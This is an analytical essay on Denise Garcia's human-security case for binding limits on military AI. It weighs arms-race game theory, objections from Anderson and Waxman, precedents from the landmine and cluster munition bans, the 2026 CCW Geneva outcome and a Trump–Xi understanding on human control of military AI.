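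Garcia's later work is broader. In *Algorithms and Decision-Making in Military Artificial Intelligence*, Garcia (2024) objected to "immoral codes", instructions to target and kill that reduce people to data. In the Global Challenges Foundation's report *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, Garcia (2026) discussed decision support systems, software that analyses intelligence and recommends actions to a commander, who still decides. Garcia fears that each army will adopt these systems to keep pace with the others, leaving less time for judgement. In a nuclear crisis, leaders might authorise a response before they understood what was happening.

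A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover these systems, because a human formally decides. Garcia therefore recommends measures to build confidence between rivals, more openness, legal accountability, technical safeguards and outside oversight. Talks on military AI more broadly have barely begun. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the first such meeting under United Nations auspices, an "informal exchange", took place in June 2026.

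### The case in six steps

Put as a formal argument, Garcia's case runs roughly as follows:

1. Security is owed to people everywhere, and not only to states.
2. People in one country can't be secure unless people elsewhere are, so no government can provide security alone.
3. A race in military AI makes people less secure, including people in the countries that race.
4. Autonomous weapons would not protect civilians well enough to make up for this.
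5. Binding limits can change what armies do, even if some powerful states reject them.
6. States should therefore agree binding limits on military AI, including a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Most governments would accept the opening step in some form. But people's interests conflict, and somebody has to define the common good. A family under missile attack may be safer if its army has autonomous interceptors, while a family in a poorer country may be safer if nobody develops the technology. Paris's complaint that human security is too vague to set priorities applies at least as much to the security of all humanity.

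Garcia argues that governments, scientists, campaigners and international bodies should work out the common good together. But in her 2026 chapter she conceded that most developing countries lack the power to help set fair rules. They do have a vote in the UN General Assembly, which backed a resolution on military AI by 165 to two in November 2024. The vote shows wide concern, but not agreement on what to prohibit. A treaty avoids part of the problem, because governments can agree to ban one kind of weapon without agreeing on the common good in general.

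Garcia answers the objection to the second step, that a rich country with good defences may stay safe while others do not, by denying that its advantage would last. In *Killer Robots*, an article urging the United States to lead a ban, Garcia (2015) predicted that autonomous weapons would spread to other states, hostile armed groups and tyrants, and took the spread of drones as a warning.

### Racing out of fear

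Even a government that dislikes the race may join it because it expects its rivals to. Tsagas (2026), in *Fears of Helping the Enemy Are Blocking International Agreements on AI*, compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged the country to "embrace the AI competition". Garcia (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Wars*, replied that the same thinking had led to 70,000 nuclear weapons during the Cold War, most of which governments later dismantled. Supporters of the race could answer that the two sides never fought each other directly, but Garcia credits that to the international legal order founded in 1945.

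A small example, which is an illustration and not Garcia's own, makes the problem more exact. States A and B each choose whether to hold back or race, and the scores measure each state's own security:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| A races | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and score 2, although each would score 3 if both held back.

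Now suppose each state subtracts *h* from its score when it races, for the harm its racing does to people anywhere. Racing then scores 4 − *h* or 2 − *h*, while holding back still scores 3 or 1, so holding back is better only if *h* is greater than 1. If both states put the harm at 1.5, racing scores 2.5 or 0.5, so both hold back and score 3. If both put it at 0.5, they still race, even though they count the harm.

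If only A counts the harm at more than 1, A holds back and B races. A scores 1, the worst result in the table, and B scores 4. A's restraint does some good, because only one state races, but A's people are less secure than if both had raced. Few governments could defend that to their voters for long. Concern for humanity therefore has to be mutual, or a treaty has to lower B's score for racing by more than 1, through sanctions or lost reputation. B would also have to expect others to notice if it cheated.

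Another of Garcia's replies concerns the 4, the payoff for racing alone. In a 2014 article that Gizmodo quoted, she warned that as the technology spread the United States "could lose the battlefield advantages that it counts on now". If this lowers the payoff to 2.5, a state that trusts its rival to hold back now does better by holding back too, even if it cares nothing for foreigners. A state that expects its rival to race still races, because racing is then worth 2 and holding back only 1.

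If the advantage from military AI fades quickly, fear alone keeps the race going, and Garcia's proposals for openness and confidence-building would address that fear well. She argues that secrecy about military AI makes states assume the worst about one another. This answer to the fear objection depends on the advantage fading quickly, but it is better than her appeal to the Cold War.

### Weapons that might spare civilians

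Anderson and Waxman's most troubling objection starts from the same concern for civilians as Garcia's case. Soldiers shoot the wrong people out of fear, panic or revenge, and they endanger civilians to protect themselves. Anderson and Waxman argued that a machine without these motives might identify targets better and use less force. Early versions could follow rigid rules, such as never firing when any person is within a set distance of the target. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they wrote that it would be "morally wrong not to seek such gains as can be had". If the purpose of security is to protect individual people, it is hard to see why a weapon that kills fewer civilians should be illegal.

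Garcia replied in *Ethics & International Affairs* that nobody had demonstrated a machine that could reliably obey the laws of war, and that less scrupulous users would get hold of the weapons. She added that a faulty system might mistake a child with a toy for a soldier with a gun, and that even a machine that obeyed the law would lack the moral judgement that a decision to kill requires.

The lack of a demonstration was a good reason for caution in 2015, but it can't justify a permanent ban, especially one that stops the research needed to settle the question. Human soldiers also mistake children for fighters, so the relevant comparison is how often soldiers and machines each do it. Garcia now lists a reduction in casualties among the possible benefits of AI in military decisions.

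Her point about unscrupulous users is much stronger, and Anderson and Waxman supply some of the evidence. They wrote that it is easy to build an unlawful autonomous weapon but difficult to build one that is lawful in the hardest settings. A careful army's rule about keeping a safe distance from people would be one of the first things a careless army removed. But they concluded that lawful armies should develop the technology and set standards for it, because others will build it anyway.

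The reply about moral judgement doesn't depend on casualty figures. Garcia thinks a machine that kills people on the basis of data violates their dignity. She can fairly call this a human security argument, since the General Assembly's 2012 definition of human security includes a right to live in dignity. A government that accepted the argument would still have to decide how many extra deaths, if any, it would tolerate to have humans make the decision to kill.

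### Whether a ban could work

Anderson and Waxman also doubted that governments could make a ban effective. The states most likely to build autonomous weapons would have little interest in it. Autonomy would arrive through many small improvements, so negotiators would struggle to define the point at which a weapon became prohibited. Members could cheat because much of the technology also has civilian uses.

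Campaigners have a partial answer to the problem of definitions: regulate the human role in an attack. The British organisation Article 36 proposed a standard of meaningful human control, under which the people behind an attack must have full information about the target area and the mission, deliberately consider the decision to kill, and be accountable for it. Iron Dome and a roaming drone could then face the same test, however they are classified. But negotiators in Geneva have still not agreed on what counts as meaningful control.

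Garcia argued in 2015 that new norms also restrain governments outside a treaty. She quoted a campaigner's prediction: "They may not join the treaty, but the treaty will join them." One of her examples was the ban on blinding laser weapons, which governments adopted before any army had used them. That was an easier case because blinding people is a specific purpose that a treaty can name, while autonomy is a feature that manufacturers can add to many weapons. The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Convention also show that states can abandon a norm they once accepted.

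Events in 2026 have mostly supported Anderson and Waxman on this point. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays a Guardian report that CCW members failed in November to agree on a mandate for a binding treaty. Garcia had already warned that taking the talks to the General Assembly might lose the major military powers.

Anderson and Waxman's alternative has not done well either. They wanted the United States and its partners to review new weapons under existing law, discuss their standards openly and let shared norms develop gradually. More than 50 states have endorsed a voluntary declaration on military AI. But according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign the declaration at a summit on responsible military AI in Spain in February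 2026. The summits' texts impose no penalties, so fear of being bound can't be the whole reason for refusing.

Anderson and Waxman called the landmine ban "very much the exception rather than the rule". Garcia can point to the later bans on cluster munitions and, in 2017, on nuclear weapons, which supporters also negotiated without waiting for the great powers. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty.

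## Whether the landmine precedent fits military AI

Comparing mines with military AI on the features that made the landmine ban possible helps show whether the ban was the exception that Anderson and Waxman took it for. The comparison has to treat autonomous weapons separately from software that only advises commanders.

| | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons | AI that advises commanders |
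|---|---|---|---|
| Can a treaty identify it? | Yes, by what sets it off | Partly, by the human role in an attack | Hardly |
| Recorded victims | Thousands a year | Few, if any, confirmed | Many people hit, but the software's share is unknown |
| Value to armies | Low for the large powers in 1997 | High and rising | High |
| Civilian uses | None | Most components | Almost all of the technology |
| Can outsiders check compliance? | Largely | Barely | Barely |
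| Can a treaty work without the leading powers? | In part | Less well | Doubtful |

A landmine is, in effect, a very crude autonomous weapon, and the Mine Ban Convention already distinguishes between mines by the human role in operating them. For example, it bans Russia's MOB mine only when the mine is used with a tripwire. This suggests that defining an autonomous weapon is feasible. Negotiators could draw a similar line for drones, but it would be harder to tell which side of the line a drone was on. A tripwire is visible, whereas a drone that waits for an operator's approval may differ from one that doesn't by a single software setting, which an army can change after the inspectors leave.

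Governments also disagree about how much to prohibit. In 2018 China proposed a definition limited to weapons that nobody can switch off, that kill indiscriminately and that change their own behaviour in unexpected ways. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban would constrain them little. Since 2021 the Red Cross has recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and restricting the rest. Governments made a similar choice in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines.

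The comparison is much weaker on military value. The large powers did not fight very hard to keep mines, but *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Autonomy is attractive partly because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that can finish the attack alone is then far more useful than one that can't.

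Landmines have no civilian use, so governments could ban their production and stockpiling outright. A similar ban on autonomous drones would be harder because their cameras, chips and image-recognition software also have civilian buyers. An army could also delete the targeting software in front of witnesses and reinstall it the next day, so a treaty would have to rely mostly on rules about use.

Compliance with those rules would be hard to check. Mines stay in the ground, where researchers can find and identify them, but the evidence of how a drone chose its target is in the attacking army's records.

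### Use without identifiable victims

Garcia conceded in 2015 that campaigning is harder against a weapon with no recorded use. Landmine campaigners could introduce diplomats to people who had lost legs, while campaigners against killer robots could only describe the harm they expected.

By November 2026 campaigners had more examples to cite. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but have not been widely deployed. Campaigners told reporters that armies had tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report, adds Sudan, but refers to "AI-assisted weapons", a wider category that includes drones with a human in charge of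 the attack.

These reports are better evidence of use than of harm. The same was true of an earlier case in Libya. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces there had used Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone in that mode.

So Garcia's concession needs updating, but part of the difficulty she identified will probably remain. A surgeon can recognise a blast mine injury, but shrapnel from a drone looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target, and a survivor usually cannot know which.

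The largest reported harm involves AI that advises people on targets. Israel and the United States used AI-enabled targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, with mass casualties, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report. The US military reportedly wants to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One officer approving all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each, and fifty officers sharing the work would have three minutes. That might be enough to confirm that a vehicle in open country is a tank, but it is very little time to find out who is inside an apartment building.

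A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would probably not cover any of this. Governments could extend Article 36's standard of meaningful human control to all attacks, but they would then be regulating how a headquarters works, and the landmine ban offers little guidance on that. It is also unclear how many of the people killed in those strikes would have survived if the armies had chosen targets without software.

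### Lasers, cluster munitions and the arms trade

Governments can ban a weapon before it has any victims. In 1995 CCW members adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, though no army had yet used them in war. The Red Cross had asked eye specialists to describe the likely injuries, which gave diplomats some of the kind of medical evidence that surgeons had gathered from landmine patients. The protocol is the best precedent for a preventive ban, and governments adopted it by consensus in the same forum that has struggled with autonomous weapons.

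But armies gave up very little. The protocol still lets them use lasers to measure distances or disable an enemy's sensors, even if this occasionally blinds someone. The closest equivalent in AI would be a ban on some narrow use that no government much wants, such as letting software launch nuclear weapons. Armies would give up far more under a ban on autonomous targeting in general.

Cluster munitions are a better test of the claim that technology will solve the humanitarian problem. Defenders of the M-85 bomblet relied on tests in which only around 1% failed to explode. Researchers who examined its use in southern Lebanon put the failure rate at about 10%. Anderson and Waxman's hope that machines might spare civilians is also a prediction about performance in battle, and a system that does well on a test range could likewise do badly in a town.

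Still, the M-85 study would be difficult to repeat for military AI. Researchers can count dud bomblets in a field, but to measure a drone's mistakes they would need to know what it was meant to target. The manufacturer could also say it had already replaced the software, which might be a good answer given how fast AI is improving.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions also complicates matters for campaigners. It exempts certain munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other safeguards, each submunition can detect and engage a single target. Governments that wanted to protect civilians therefore accepted a machine's ability to find its own target as part of the solution.

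The Arms Trade Treaty is a precedent for getting past a veto. After three states blocked consensus in 2013, the General Assembly adopted the finished text within days by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions. The United States voted in favour. A treaty on autonomous weapons has a comparable number of supporters, but it has no finished text, and its opponents include the United States and Russia.

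On 29 October 2026, 163 countries in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted to call on the CCW to move to negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Another nine countries abstained.

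An "instrument" need not be a treaty, though, so the vote overstates support for binding law. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's own count, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is a better guide. The difference of 65 presumably includes governments that would accept voluntary guidelines and others that didn't speak in Geneva.

### What Geneva decided

The 128 members of the CCW began their Review Conference on 16 November 2026. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their plan for 25 days of talks in 2027, based on elements that government experts had agreed in September. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable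 of 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in a draft protocol.

The Red Cross wanted binding rules within a year. The United States preferred that each government set its own controls under existing humanitarian law, and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued in informal meetings. On the last day the Egyptian delegation, one of those kept out, shouted at the chair.

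European governments were divided, and some governments' positions were unclear. In October, France, Germany and Italy were among 50 states calling for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). Britain did not join the call. By the conference, France was suggesting a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. The Guardian lists both, along with Britain, among the governments that resisted a new law. France and Germany may have changed their minds, or they may have been looking for an agreement the United States would sign.

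Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed through the final night. He works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, but he includes enough of the drafts to show what the majority conceded. Friday's draft still proposed a protocol of some kind. At around two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three.

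On 21 November the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under international humanitarian law. Government experts will meet in March and August 2027 and report back in 2028. The members did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding.

This is a small advance on the previous mandate. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the 2023 wording, under which experts were to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". They now have to produce the instrument. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the September text a sufficient basis for negotiations, although the text did not reflect all the progress made. But the nature of the instrument, the main thing the conference had to settle, is as open as it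 was in 2023.

### Leaving the CCW or staying

Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. The consensus rule lets either Russia or the United States block whatever the experts produce in 2028, and neither has given much reason to think it won't. The last protocol members adopted, in 2003, covered clearing explosives after a war rather than restricting a weapon. Reuters reported that some former military officials also thought states should be ready to consider another forum.

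Supporters of leaving the CCW have a good historical argument. CCW members failed to agree on negotiating a cluster munitions ban in November 2006, and Norway immediately announced a separate process. Governments began it in Oslo in February 2007 and adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who took part in that work, probably had those fifteen months in mind when she told the Guardian how quickly treaties can be negotiated.

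The seven states behind the one-year plan could form the core group. Austria drafted the Mine Ban Convention, and Mexico helped take the Arms Trade Treaty to the General Assembly. The group could follow either example. A process like Ottawa's would admit governments that already accepted the aim of a ban, which would protect the text from exceptions. Negotiating in the General Assembly would let poorer countries outside the CCW participate fully, but opponents would also take part and could weaken the draft. In both cases the treaty would bind only the states that joined.

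The case for staying in the Geneva talks starts with which states take part. China, Iran, Ukraine and several NATO members had all expressed support for a new protocol or a willingness to consider one, and it is far from certain that they would follow Austria and Mexico into a process without the United States and Russia. Ukraine is unlikely to accept limits on its drones that don't apply to Russia's. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose government wanted a treaty, urged delegates not to leave "with empty hands". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a release in which the Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward", though the ministry was partly praising its own diplomats, who chaired the conference.

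A treaty banning a weapon can deprive its makers of customers even if the countries that produce it don't join, as the Mine Ban Convention did. This would work less well for autonomous weapons. Turkey and South Korea, which have large arms industries, resisted binding rules in Geneva, as did the United States and Israel. A small state that wants an autonomous drone can also assemble much of it from civilian parts. The effect on reputation might be larger, but it depends on people being able to tell that an army has broken the rule.

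Negotiating outside the CCW seems the better choice for governments that want a binding rule against weapons that hunt people, though it would probably achieve less than the landmine ban did. Waiting until 2028 is unlikely to change Russia's position, and two more years of production and battlefield use may leave more armies dependent on the weapons by the time anyone drafts a ban. These governments can still attend CCW meetings, as supporters of the cluster munitions treaty did. In 2011 those supporters helped defeat a weaker CCW protocol that would have let states outside the treaty go on using many cluster munitions.

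### The understanding between Washington and Beijing

While delegates argued in Geneva, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and discussed some of the same weapons for different reasons. On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that advanced AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

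China's account was more general. It said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement after the talks ("US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...", November 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

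An agreement like this can succeed where a humanitarian treaty can't because it doesn't require either government to care about foreign civilians. Both have a reason to hold back if they fear that a machine, their own or the other's, will start a war that neither wants. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi similarly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding would also bind the two countries whose absence would most weaken a treaty, and under Bessent's broader wording it would cover software that advises commanders.

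It protects individual people much less. If "major military actions" means offensives and missile launches, a drone could still choose and kill one man on a road without a human decision, and neither government would have violated its commitment. The requirement that humans be "involved" is also easy to meet, since an officer who approves a target every few seconds would satisfy it. That may be enough for two states trying to avoid an accidental war, but from the standpoint of human security, the killing of one man matters as much as an offensive.

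The Shenzhen understanding could still help a treaty if it made human control a normal expectation, which other governments could then write into law. So far the United States has not treated it that way. It told the Geneva conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, but it remained reluctant to accept binding rules.
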